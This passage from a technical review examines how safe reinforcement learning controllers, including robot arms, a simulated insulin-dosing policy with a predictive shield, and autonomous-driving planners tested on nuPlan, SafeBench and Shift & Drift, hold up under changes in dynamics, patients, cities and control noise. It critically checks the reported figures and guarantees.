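A policy might also forget how to be safe. In a third test by Coursey and colleagues, a robot arm trains for two million steps each on closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A mug of coffee stands between the arm and its goal, and the constraint cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. This constraint is the same in every task, but CPO's cost jumped when the task switched from the tap to the button. It jumped again at the same switch in the second round, after CPO had already learned the button task.

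Safe EWC showed no such jump, but it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches its goal may have fewer chances to knock over the mug. Although Safe EWC had lower costs than CPO just after the switch, its total cost over the whole button task was 42,172, about five times CPO's 8,388. Safe EWC's runs varied widely, however.

The cost limit may partly explain why PPO-Lagrangian completed only 12 per cent of its tasks and PID-Lagrangian only 1 per cent. Coursey and colleagues kept the limit of 25 from the speed tasks because they considered 25 degrees of tilt acceptable. In the speed tasks, however, the limit applies to the sum over an episode. If it does here too, a mug that tilts by one degree for 25 of an episode's 500 steps reaches the limit.

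All three tests assume that changes are abrupt and large, that the agent knows when each one happens, and that the constraint is soft. EWC needs to know when a change happens because it must store the weights at the end of each stage, but changes such as brake wear come without notice. Coursey and colleagues expect subtler changes to require less adaptation but to be harder to detect. They also report that, in one set of training curves, violations increased at the start of new tasks for every method, including Safe EWC. Such an increase is tolerable under a soft constraint if the controller recovers quickly, but not under a hard constraint.

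### New patients for an insulin controller

Unlike the robots, which could practise after each fault, a medical controller cannot learn by trial and error on a patient, so it has to be safe with a new patient from the start. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated people with diabetes. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patient does not always accept. Its inputs are glucose monitor readings, the insulin still active in the body and a record of meals. It cannot observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the body absorbs and clears it. These hidden parameters differ between patients.

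Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe RL algorithms for each of nine patient groups. The groups cover three age bands, each divided into type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. Each policy trained on a single patient in one-day episodes. The zero-shot test used other patients and lasted seven simulated days, which gives small errors more time to build up.

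The main measure is time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A separate risk index gives extra weight to low glucose, which is the more immediate danger. The table shows time in range without a shield and the change in percentage points when Kwon and colleagues added one.

| Algorithm | Training patients (%) | New patients, no shield (%) | Shield's effect, type 1 | Shield's effect, type 2 with pump | Shield's effect, type 2 without pump |
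|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

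PCPO controlled glucose badly for all patients. The other seven methods lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on new patients. CPO lost 10.6 points, which is about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety targets. All seven methods met both targets on the training patients, but none met either on new patients.

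This is strong evidence that safety in training does not automatically carry over, because the same loss appears in seven algorithms that enforce their constraints in different ways. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because some of the new patients may simply be harder to treat. Only training a policy on each of them would show how much of the loss was avoidable. The measures are clinical outcomes, which are more meaningful to a doctor than the constraint cost used in training but do not show how far each policy exceeded its own cost limit.

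### How the glucose shield predicts

The shield that Kwon and colleagues added takes the insulin doses the policy is most likely to choose, pairs each with every available meal size, and predicts how each pair would affect the individual patient's glucose.

The forecast starts from a set of basis trajectories, which are patterns of glucose response that a neural network has learned from simulated records. To fit them to a new patient, the predictor computes the weights *w* that best reproduce the patient's own earlier readings:

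$$w^*=\arg\min_w\ \|G w-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

*G* holds the glucose changes each basis trajectory gives for those earlier periods, *y* holds the actual changes, and λ penalizes extreme weights. The forecast applies these weights to the current situation and adds the resulting changes to the latest reading. Only the weights differ between patients, so neither the policy nor the network needs retraining. Over two hours, the forecasts had a mean error of 2.8 mg/dL.

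The shield makes a recommendation less likely, but does not rule it out, if forecast glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold somewhat below 180. If glucose is already below 60, a fixed emergency rule takes over, which gives the patient carbohydrates and blocks all insulin.

Kwon and colleagues switch off the predictive check when blood glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, leaving the policy to act alone. They do this because small errors near the boundary caused the shield to overreact, for instance by repeatedly recommending emergency carbohydrates. But low blood glucose begins at 70, so the check is off as a patient's glucose falls into the dangerous range.

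Their safety proof has the same gap. It does not cover actions that fail the check but that the policy still selects, or the band in which the check is off. For actions that pass the check, the proof relies on the shield's lower threshold of 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than that margin with probability at most α, such an action keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α.

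### What the shield recovered

The headline gain of 13 to 14 points comes from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in one group, people with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. In that group, the shield raised time in range to 95 per cent for CPO and 93 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. Gains elsewhere were mostly smaller. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points for type 1 diabetes, but the eight results in their table average 4.5. The 6.1 figure is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved.

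In the group without pumps, the shield slightly increased time in range for PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but made glucose levels more variable, which is a risk in itself. The shield also selects from doses the policy is already likely to choose, so it can do little to improve a policy as poor as PCPO's.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It gave a large dose of insulin when glucose was high, which pushed glucose too low. That triggered a recommendation to eat, which raised glucose again. A safety component can therefore create new dangers when it doesn't account for the delayed effects of its own interventions. The predictive shield avoids this loop, but Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts.

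### A shield that adapts to friction and mass

A similar approach works for robots whose physical properties vary. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) used two Safety-Gymnasium robots, Point and Car, on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. At the start of each episode they drew new values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. These values were between 0.3 and 1.7 in training. The test used values outside that range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and more obstacles. The cost limit was zero.

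The shield estimates the robot's dynamics from its recent movements. A pre-trained network supplies a fixed set of basis functions *g*ᵢ, and the predicted next state is

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

Least squares finds the coefficients *b*ᵢ that best match the movements observed so far. A robot on a slippery floor soon has different coefficients from one on a rough floor. The policy also takes the coefficients as input, so both it and the shield adapt without retraining.

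At each time step the shield goes through the following procedure:

1. It checks whether the robot is far enough from every hazard that no single action could cause a violation. If so, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise it samples several actions from the policy and predicts the state that each would lead to.
3. It subtracts a safety margin from each predicted distance to a hazard. The margin grows with the shield's recent prediction errors.
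4. It picks at random among the highest-ranked actions whose distance is still positive. If there are none, it takes the least bad one.

The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a bound Γ for the next one. Kwon and colleagues aimed for a bound that the error would exceed only 2 per cent of the time. The shield subtracts 2Γ from the predicted clearance, because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. Suppose an action is predicted to leave the robot 0.10 metres clear of a hazard. With Γ at 0.03 metres, 0.04 metres remain and the shield permits the action. If the predictions become less accurate on an unfamiliar floor and Γ rises to 0.06 metres, the margin falls to −0.02 metres and the shield blocks the action.

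For the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects those errors and does not apply the margin. Protection is therefore weakest at the start, when the estimate of the new dynamics is also poorest.

The theoretical guarantee is loose as well. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta+\bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta),$$

where δ is the chance that the error exceeds the bound, and ε̄ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how often the shield fails to find a safe action. If it always finds one, the bound is 2 per cent, or 20 steps in an episode of 1,000. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, the bound rises to 6.9 per cent, or 69 steps. Nobody knows ε̄ in advance, and at its maximum of 1 the bound permits a violation at every step.

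In the experiments, the shield worked best with a training objective that steers the policy away from actions with high expected cost. In Kwon and colleagues' plots for the unfamiliar dynamics, this combination comes close to the ideal of high reward and few violations on all four tasks. CPO and Saute, an algorithm that tracks how much of the cost allowance remains, also had few violations but earned less reward. Results for the other algorithms varied widely. The competing algorithms had one advantage, since they received the true values of the hidden parameters and the new method did not. However, the comparison rests on three training runs per method, and the extra obstacles make it hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the new dynamics.

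The safety check ran on 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task. The full method took 5 to 45 per cent longer per episode than the base algorithm, RCPO. This delay may be acceptable for a slow robot but would matter more for a vehicle in traffic.

### Larger changes and combinations of changes

Methods that resist a small change may fail under a large one. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, under 220 disturbances in walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. The disturbances altered the robot's physics, observations, actions or timing, among other things. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew, and the robust algorithms' lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Testing only at a mild level would therefore overstate the benefit of robust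 algorithms under severe disturbances.

An algorithm's intended purpose also did not reliably predict its strengths. Designers had trained one algorithm against false observations, but it performed best against both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, the strongest algorithms scored less than half as much as normal. Delay alone reduced a simulated walking robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes it fall over.

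Most of these results concern reward, but a smaller experiment also measured constraint cost. A robot arm had to open a drawer without exceeding a budget for joint strain. SPiDR-PPO, a robust safe method that penalises actions whose outcome is uncertain, reached 99.6 per cent performance and stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes. DR-PPO, which trains under varied physics but has no safety constraint, matched that performance but exceeded the budget in every episode. The experiment included only two robust safe methods, so it is weak evidence about such methods in general.

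Chen and colleagues' software can also vary the strength of a disturbance over time or switch it on and off, which would allow tests of gradual drift. But their main results compare sources and levels of disturbance rather than gradual and sudden change. Drift is the least studied of the four kinds of change in these experiments.

### A change in the middle of a task

A run that fails after a change might have failed without it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every case twice. Both runs have the same task, starting state and random seed, and the robot arm performs the same actions until its gripper comes close to the object it must grasp. One run then continues normally. In the other, a single change occurs without the controller being told, such as a new position for the target, a shifted camera, noise in the images or an obstacle in the way. Any difference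 in the outcome is due to the change and what follows from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 policies on 8,000 such pairs. Most of the policies were large pre-trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Every policy's task completion rate fell after a change, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target was the most damaging change for 11 of the 14.

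The average drop in success can also understate how many runs a change breaks, because some runs that fail without the change succeed with it. MolmoAct2 had the best success rate after a change, but that rate was still 13.4 points lower than without one. It succeeded without the change and failed with it in 1,336 pairs, and the reverse happened in 264, so the change broke about a fifth of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

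The timing of a change matters too. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues shifted the camera before the run began or partway through. The X-VLA policy succeeded in 68.2 per cent of cases with the normal camera, 1.3 per cent when the camera was shifted from the start and 12.4 per cent when it was shifted partway through. A late change was easier on average because the arm had already made progress. But in 84 cases across three policies, the policy could handle the new camera position from the start but failed when the camera moved partway through. A test that changes conditions only before each episode would miss these failures.

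One possible explanation is that many of these policies plan several movements at once and carry them out before receiving a new image. After a change, the arm may therefore complete a few movements that suit the old scene. Zhang and colleagues varied how often four of the policies received a new image, but at every setting the success rate remained 11 to 23 points lower with a change than without one. More frequent images even lowered the success rate for two of the policies.

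*LIBERO-MAX* measures task completion, so a run counts as a success even if the arm hits the new obstacle before completing the task. The same design would work for safety if a tester recorded constraint cost in both runs of each pair and counted the cases where the policy stayed within the limit without the change but exceeded it with the change. For a shield, the pairs would show whether estimates that still include data from before the change cause violations in the steps right after it.

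Pairing can also reveal small effects. Suppose the fast route's risk rises from 0.2 to 0.22 and the delivery vehicle still takes that route on half of its trips. Over 1,000 trips, the expected number of close passes rises from 100 to 110. Two independent sets of 1,000 trips typically differ by about 14 through chance, enough to hide the increase. If both sets use the same random events, the higher risk only adds close passes to those that would have happened anyway. The expected difference is still 10, but the typical error falls to about 3.

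## What would a realistic driving test include?

A realistic driving test would put the controller in traffic that reacts to it, on roads it did not train on, with imperfect steering, brakes and sensors. It would also count harm separately from progress. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with a benchmark that covers five unfamiliar cities and disturbed controls. But the pedestrians and cyclists in its scenes never react, and the software under test receives the exact position of everything around it.

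In driving research, the planner is the component that decides how the vehicle moves. It can be a trained policy, a set of hand-written rules or a mixture of the two.

### From simple simulators to recorded traffic

The driving tests that need the least computation run in small simulators such as highway-env, where a few cars follow fixed rules on simple roads. They can show whether a method learns the basics of steering, keeping its distance and respecting a limit. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), for example, compares methods meant for driving tasks in which no violation is acceptable. However, success on an easy road is weak evidence that a method can handle traffic. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues note that early driving policies could learn from a simple reward only where there were no other road users. One such reward is forward speed, with the run ending at any infraction.

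In a log-replay test, the planner controls the vehicle from a recorded drive, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. nuPlan, a widely used platform of this kind, uses a two-dimensional map and 15-second scenes from real drives. Val14, a common test set, contains 1,118 of these scenes.

The roads and the mix of situations are therefore real, but the other road users cannot respond. If the delivery vehicle brakes for a cyclist whom the recorded driver overtook, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the delivery vehicle. This can distort training as well as testing. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier method that penalised only collisions and leaving the road, so staying parked should have been the best strategy. The policy learned to drive anyway, partly because it also imitated human drivers and partly because replayed cars crashed into it when it stood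 still.

nuPlan gives each scene a closed-loop score from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, but a serious failure sets it to zero. Serious failures include an at-fault collision, leaving the road and covering less than a fifth of the distance that the human driver covered. A planner that crashes and a planner that hardly moves can therefore get the same score.

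### Drivers who react

nuPlan can also let the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) control the other cars. Each car then follows the centre of its lane, speeds up towards a desired speed and slows as it closes on the vehicle ahead. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the platform, excludes pedestrians and cyclists from this on the grounds that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. Even in the reactive mode, then, no cyclist ever brakes for the delivery vehicle.

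IDM cars drive crudely, and *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) warns that their reactions can be unnatural. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, give the example of a junction where an IDM car always forces its way through because it doesn't negotiate with the tested vehicle. They replaced IDM with a neural network trained on recorded traffic for the cars most likely to interact with the tested vehicle. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses another learned traffic model, SMART, for the same purpose.

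Replacing cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with cars controlled by a learned model reversed the ranking of two planners on a set of difficult scenes. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that simulates several possible paths and picks the one that scores best. Its test score fell from 75.19 to 67.33. The Diffusion Planner, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. PDM-Closed uses IDM in its own planning, so IDM traffic closely matches the assumptions in its rules. On a random set of scenes, PDM-Closed led in both kinds of traffic.

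The learned cars are closer to real ones on several measures, including how often vehicles come within a short time of colliding. But they may give imitation planners an advantage. Both the learned cars and the imitation planners copy recorded drivers, and the cars that Peng and colleagues did not replace still follow their recordings, so a planner that drives like the original human meets traffic that suits it. Replaying the human's own path scored 85.85 among the learned cars and only 68.80 among IDM cars. Since a planner's score depends partly on how well it matches the traffic around it, a careful tester would report scores in both kinds of traffic.

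### Dangerous scenarios on demand

Recorded drives contain few emergencies. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate of one safety-critical situation in about 30,000 miles, so it generates such situations in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator. It starts from eight situations that often precede a crash, such as an unprotected left turn or another driver running a red light, and varies them with four algorithms. One algorithm learns where a cyclist should start to cause a collision. Another searches for dangerous trajectories that still obey traffic rules and physics.

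Xu and colleagues tested four reinforcement learning controllers in 3,140 scenarios and kept the 2,352 in which at least two controllers crashed. Good scores in ordinary traffic did not predict good scores in these dangerous scenarios. The controller trained with an algorithm called SAC had the highest overall score in ordinary driving (0.833 out of 1) and the lowest in the dangerous ones (0.497).

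The same four controllers crashed in 60 to 83 per cent of the selected scenarios, partly because of how the scenarios were selected. A scenario was included only if at least two of the four controllers crashed in it, so if every run repeats exactly, the average crash rate must be at least 50 per cent. The rule also doesn't exclude scenarios in which no driver could have avoided the crash, so an impossible scenario counts against a controller as much as a hard one.

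Later work has made generated traffic more lifelike. Peng and colleagues describe generators based on diffusion models, which turn random noise into trajectories for a group of vehicles. A tester can guide these generators to produce dangerous situations, using a cost function or instructions from a large language model. They still perform poorly in long runs because small prediction errors accumulate. interPlan avoids this problem by altering recorded scenes to create rare situations, and its full test set contains 335.

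Other tests place several hazards on one route. Jaeger and colleagues used 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, each with between 5 and 21 scripted hazards. Their own policy, CaRL, had a driving score of 64 out of 100. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it receives advance information about each hazard that no real vehicle would have. They also calculated that a planner that handles each hazard successfully 84 per cent of the time would commit about 14 infractions on a route with about 90 hazards, and score 0.6 out of 100. A planner that looks competent in separate 15-second scenes could therefore do very badly on a long drive.

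### Simulated sensors

The nuPlan planners do not have to find pedestrians in camera images. Full sensor simulation tests this step by generating the images and laser-scanner (lidar) readings that a real vehicle would receive. Xu and colleagues used CARLA to search for vehicle positions that confuse lidar software. One recognition network's overlap with the correct labels fell from 0.81 to 0.40, while another's fell only from 0.96 to 0.88. But they tested recognition on its own, so the results do not show how many of these errors would have caused a crash.

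Simulating the whole process from sensor input to driving decision takes a lot of computing time. Jaeger and colleagues report that CARLA can take up to 60 seconds to reset between runs, which slows training considerably. CARLA also uses artificial towns. Of the sensor-based benchmarks that Peng and colleagues compare, only Bench2Drive-R combines real recordings with traffic that reacts.

### Five unfamiliar cities

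Canevaro and colleagues prioritized realistic locations over realistic sensors. They took planners trained on nuPlan's recordings from North America and Singapore and tested them zero-shot on 1,182 scenes from Munich (205), Stuttgart (206), Sindelfingen (490), Berlin (101) and San Francisco (180). The scenes have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's, and some take place in car parks or pedestrian areas.

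The recordings come from drones because a recording made from a car has blind spots. If a planner leaves the car's original path, it may drive through space that looks empty only because the car's sensors missed the people there. A drone captures everyone, but its recording has no vehicle for the planner to take over, so Canevaro and colleagues chose suitable cars from the traffic. They replayed each car's real path and discarded the scene if that path led to an at-fault collision, left the road or made too little progress. A person then inspected the rest. This addresses a weakness of SafeBench, because every remaining scene has at least one safe path when the other road users behave as recorded.

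The table gives closed-loop scores, average progress relative to the human driver, and the share of scenes without an at-fault collision. PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner imitate human drivers, PLUTO adds a rule-based check to imitation, and CaRL uses reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Val14 score, log replay | New cities score, log replay | New cities score, reacting cars | Progress, log replay (%) | No at-fault collision, log replay (%) | No at-fault collision, reacting cars (%) |
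|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 96.39 | 90.71 | 71.63 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 78.25 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 49.95 | 50.21 | 89.25 | 90.10 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 49.44 | 36.22 | 86.04 | 83.76 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 63.03 | 39.14 | 88.98 | 89.33 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 49.39 | 48.65 | 78.93 | 71.99 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 70.27 | 83.29 | 89.25 | 84.43 |

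The five planners score within 10 points of one another on Val14, but in the new cities the gap between best and worst is almost 39 points. The Diffusion Planner did worst in Munich, where it scored 21.50, 76 per cent below its 89.87 on Val14. Canevaro and colleagues blame complex encounters with pedestrians that were missing from its training. Their explanation is plausible, but road layout, crowding and local driving habits all changed at once, and the researchers leave separating these causes to future work.

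The human recording is a useful baseline only in log replay. When the other cars react, the recorded path can't adapt to them, and following it leads to an at-fault collision in more than a fifth of scenes.

### What CaRL's lead consists of

In log replay, CaRL beat PDM-Closed by 24.5 points, although both avoided at-fault collisions in 89.25 per cent of scenes. The lead came mainly from progress. PDM-Closed covered less than a fifth of the human driver's distance in a third of scenes, and each of those scenes scored zero.

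Most of CaRL's lead also came from one city, Sindelfingen, where it scored 73.51 and PDM-Closed scored 27.22. Sindelfingen has 490 of the 1,182 scenes, so it accounts for about 19 points of the 24.5-point lead. CaRL led by about 9 points across the other four cities, and in Munich the two scored almost the same (57.59 and 57.02).

When the other cars could react, CaRL had an at-fault collision in 15.6 per cent of scenes (about 184), compared with 9.9 per cent (about 117) for PDM-Closed. But CaRL covered 84 per cent of the human's progress, while PDM-Closed covered 53 per cent, so their collision rates were almost the same relative to distance. A delivery firm that must complete its routes would care about collisions per kilometre, but under a cost limit that applies to each episode, PDM-Closed is the safer planner.

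Canevaro and colleagues suggest three reasons for CaRL's resilience. Its reward covers the same things as the nuPlan score, its random exploration in training taught it to recover from mistakes, and it trained with both replayed and reacting cars. The reward at each time step is

$$r_t = RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T,$$

where *RC*ₜ is the percentage of the route completed in that step, each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for a lesser breach such as speeding, and *T* is an extra penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light. A major infraction also ends the episode, so the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned.

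Jaeger and colleagues designed this reward for CARLA so that the policy with the highest reward would also have the highest test score, and they needed only small changes for nuPlan. The imitation planners learned to match human paths, which is not what the test scores. CaRL's lead over them may therefore come from training for the test rather than from reinforcement learning. Canevaro and colleagues reply that PDM-Closed also chooses its path by criteria like those of the test and still did badly. This shows that a matching objective is not enough by itself, but the match may still have contributed to CaRL's lead.

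They tested only one planner trained by reinforcement learning, CaRL, and accept that they cannot separate the effects of its reward, its closed-loop training and its flexibility. Testing a second RL planner with a different reward would help separate them. CaRL is also not a safe RL method in the strict sense, because it has no separate constraint cost or cost limit. How often it crashes depends on how its reward balances progress against the penalties.

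### Moving the thresholds

In the new cities, the recorded human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65 under nuPlan's default thresholds, mainly because of safety violations in scenes where Canevaro and colleagues judged that the human had driven safely. On a crowded street, a driver may pass close to others or briefly leave the lane to let someone through. The defaults would have penalised planners for normal local driving, so Canevaro and colleagues loosened several thresholds.

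| Measure | Default | New cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance outside the drivable area that counts as a violation | 0.3 m | 3.0 m |
| Distance against the traffic that counts as a violation | 6 m | 10 m |
| Shortest permitted time to collision | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Hardest comfortable braking | 4.05 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

The reasoning is sound, but the new values are lenient. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, a vehicle may now come within 2.5 metres of another road user instead of 5. A car 3 metres outside the drivable area could be on a pavement among pedestrians. In log replay, every planner passed the drivable-area check in at least 97 per cent of scenes, so the check no longer shows much difference between them.

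The benchmark scored all the planners with the same thresholds, so the comparison between them is fair. Looser thresholds can only raise a planner's score, so the measured drop in scores from Val14 to the new cities is, if anything, an underestimate. However, the ranking might differ under stricter thresholds, and Canevaro and colleagues report a score under the default thresholds only for the human recording. At-fault collisions are the strongest safety evidence in the benchmark because they do not depend on any of these thresholds.

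### Noise in steering and acceleration

The benchmark's other track disturbs the vehicle itself. At each step the planner commands an acceleration and a steering rate, and Canevaro and colleagues add an error to both. In the white-noise version the error is independent at every step:

$$u^{\text{applied}}_k=u^{\text{commanded}}_k+\sigma\,\varepsilon_k,\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here *u* is either the acceleration or the steering command, ε is a random draw from a normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of that randomness. The low, middle and high levels of σ are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians per second for steering.

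The correlated version imitates lasting faults, such as a misaligned wheel or a crosswind. The error *x* carries over from one step to the next, shrinking towards zero while new randomness comes in:

$$u^{\text{applied}}_k=u^{\text{commanded}}_k+x_k,\qquad x_{k+1}=(1-\theta\,\Delta t)\,x_k+\sigma\,\varepsilon_k\sqrt{\Delta t}.$$

Δ*t* is the length of a step, and θ is the rate at which the error shrinks, set to 2 per second. An error therefore loses most of its influence after about half a second.

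Canevaro and colleagues use the same three values of σ in both versions so that the results are directly comparable, but the same σ does not give equal disturbances. The correlated error settles at a typical size of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\theta}}=\frac{\sigma}{2},$$

half that of white noise. It accumulates differently, however. If the planner makes no corrections, the total error in speed after a time *T* of several seconds is typically

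$$\sigma\sqrt{T\,\Delta t}\ \text{ for white noise}\qquad\text{and about}\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\theta}\sqrt{T}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{T}\ \text{ for correlated noise.}$$

White-noise errors tend to cancel from one step to the next, and more of them cancel when the steps are shorter. Correlated noise therefore produces more drift when steps are shorter than 0.25 seconds (√Δ*t* < 0.5). With the 0.1-second steps that Peng and colleagues use, ten seconds of high-level noise would change the vehicle's speed by about 1.5 metres per second if the noise is white and about 2.4 if it is correlated.

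The table shows Val14 scores in log replay, averaged over three random seeds.

| Planner | No noise | White, high | Correlated, middle | Correlated, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 80.05 | 70.45 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 54.46 | 42.69 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 72.08 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 68.03 | 52.90 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 92.39 | 87.08 |

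CaRL lost at most 8 per cent of its score in either traffic mode. In one plotted run with correlated noise, the Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred. During training, CaRL chose its acceleration and steering partly at random, so it had already learned to correct errors in those controls. The other planners output a path, which a separate controller converts into commands.

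At the high noise level, PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner scored about 10 points lower with correlated noise than with white noise. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners cannot recover from errors that persist over several steps. But the correlated noise also caused more drift. It is fairer to compare middle-level correlated noise with high-level white noise, because with 0.1-second steps they produce nearly the same uncorrected drift (about 1.6 and 1.5 metres per second after ten seconds). All five planners then score 2 to 5 points higher with the correlated noise. So the amount of drift may explain the 10-point gap without any special weakness to persistent errors. However, white noise also makes the ride jerkier, which lowers the score and complicates this comparison.

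Canevaro and colleagues also combined the two tracks. Noise lowered scores less in the new cities than on Val14, although they report that it compounds the new cities' difficulty. High correlated noise lowered the Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points on Val14 but only 7 in the new cities, and PDM-Closed's by 22 and 7. Many scenes in the new cities already scored zero, so noise could not lower their scores further, and the looser thresholds allow some drifting. Separate counts of collisions under noise would show whether noise also increased the danger less in the new cities.

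### Constrained policies on recorded roads

CaRL has no cost limit, so its results don't show how well methods that enforce one can drive. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained five of these methods on real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan's Boston recordings. They used 5,000 scenes from each for training and 1,000 for testing, with background cars that react. The policy receives lidar-like distance readings up to 50 metres and sets acceleration and steering. Colliding or leaving the road adds 2 units of constraint cost.

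They also trained a version of each method that receives a forecast of danger. After each training run, the software labels the moments before each violation with the number of steps left until it occurred, up to 60. A second network learns to predict these labels, and the policy takes its forecast as an extra input. Unlike a shield, the forecast never blocks an action.

The table shows mean constraint cost per scene. The last two columns are zero-shot tests on the other collection, without the forecast.

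| Method | Waymo | Waymo, with forecast | nuPlan | nuPlan, with forecast | Trained on nuPlan, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 2.85 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 | 2.95 | 9.70 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 | 7.61 | 2.50 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 | 2.22 | 3.23 |

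Replaying the human drivers gave a mean cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan. Among policies tested on the collection they had trained on, the lowest mean cost was 1.15 on both, about 7 times the human figure on Waymo and 16 times on nuPlan. These methods constrain average cost, but Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not state the limit, so readers cannot tell whether any policy met it. Costs varied widely between scenes. With CPO on Waymo, the standard deviation was 6.38 around a mean of 2.00, which suggests that a minority of scenes had very high costs.

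The forecast lowered mean cost in seven of the ten comparisons on familiar data. It raised mean cost in the other three, and on nuPlan it more than doubled the cost of TRPO-PID and OnCRPO. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of the differences are statistically significant, but their test treats the 1,000 scenes as the sample, and their training used only four random seeds. The test is therefore good evidence that two trained policies differ on such scenes, but weaker evidence that the forecast would help again after retraining.

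The forecast helped more clearly when the lidar readings contained random errors. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, while the version with the forecast stayed below 3. Its actions also changed less when the readings changed. However, the lidar errors were independent from step to step, and the drift calculations for *Shift & Drift* show why a lasting sensor fault might have different effects. The forecast also takes 52 milliseconds to compute, about half of a 0.1-second control step.

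Unlike the insulin experiment described earlier, the tests on the other collection include policies that trained on the unfamiliar scenes, which shows how much of the harm was avoidable. On the Waymo scenes, every method had a higher cost if it had trained on nuPlan instead of Waymo, and OnCRPO's cost was almost three times as high. On the nuPlan scenes, training on Waymo instead of nuPlan nearly quadrupled TRPO-PID's cost but made CPO safer. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the greater variety of the Waymo scenes helped. Those scenes contain 85 vehicles on average, compared with 52 in nuPlan, and have longer routes with more junctions.

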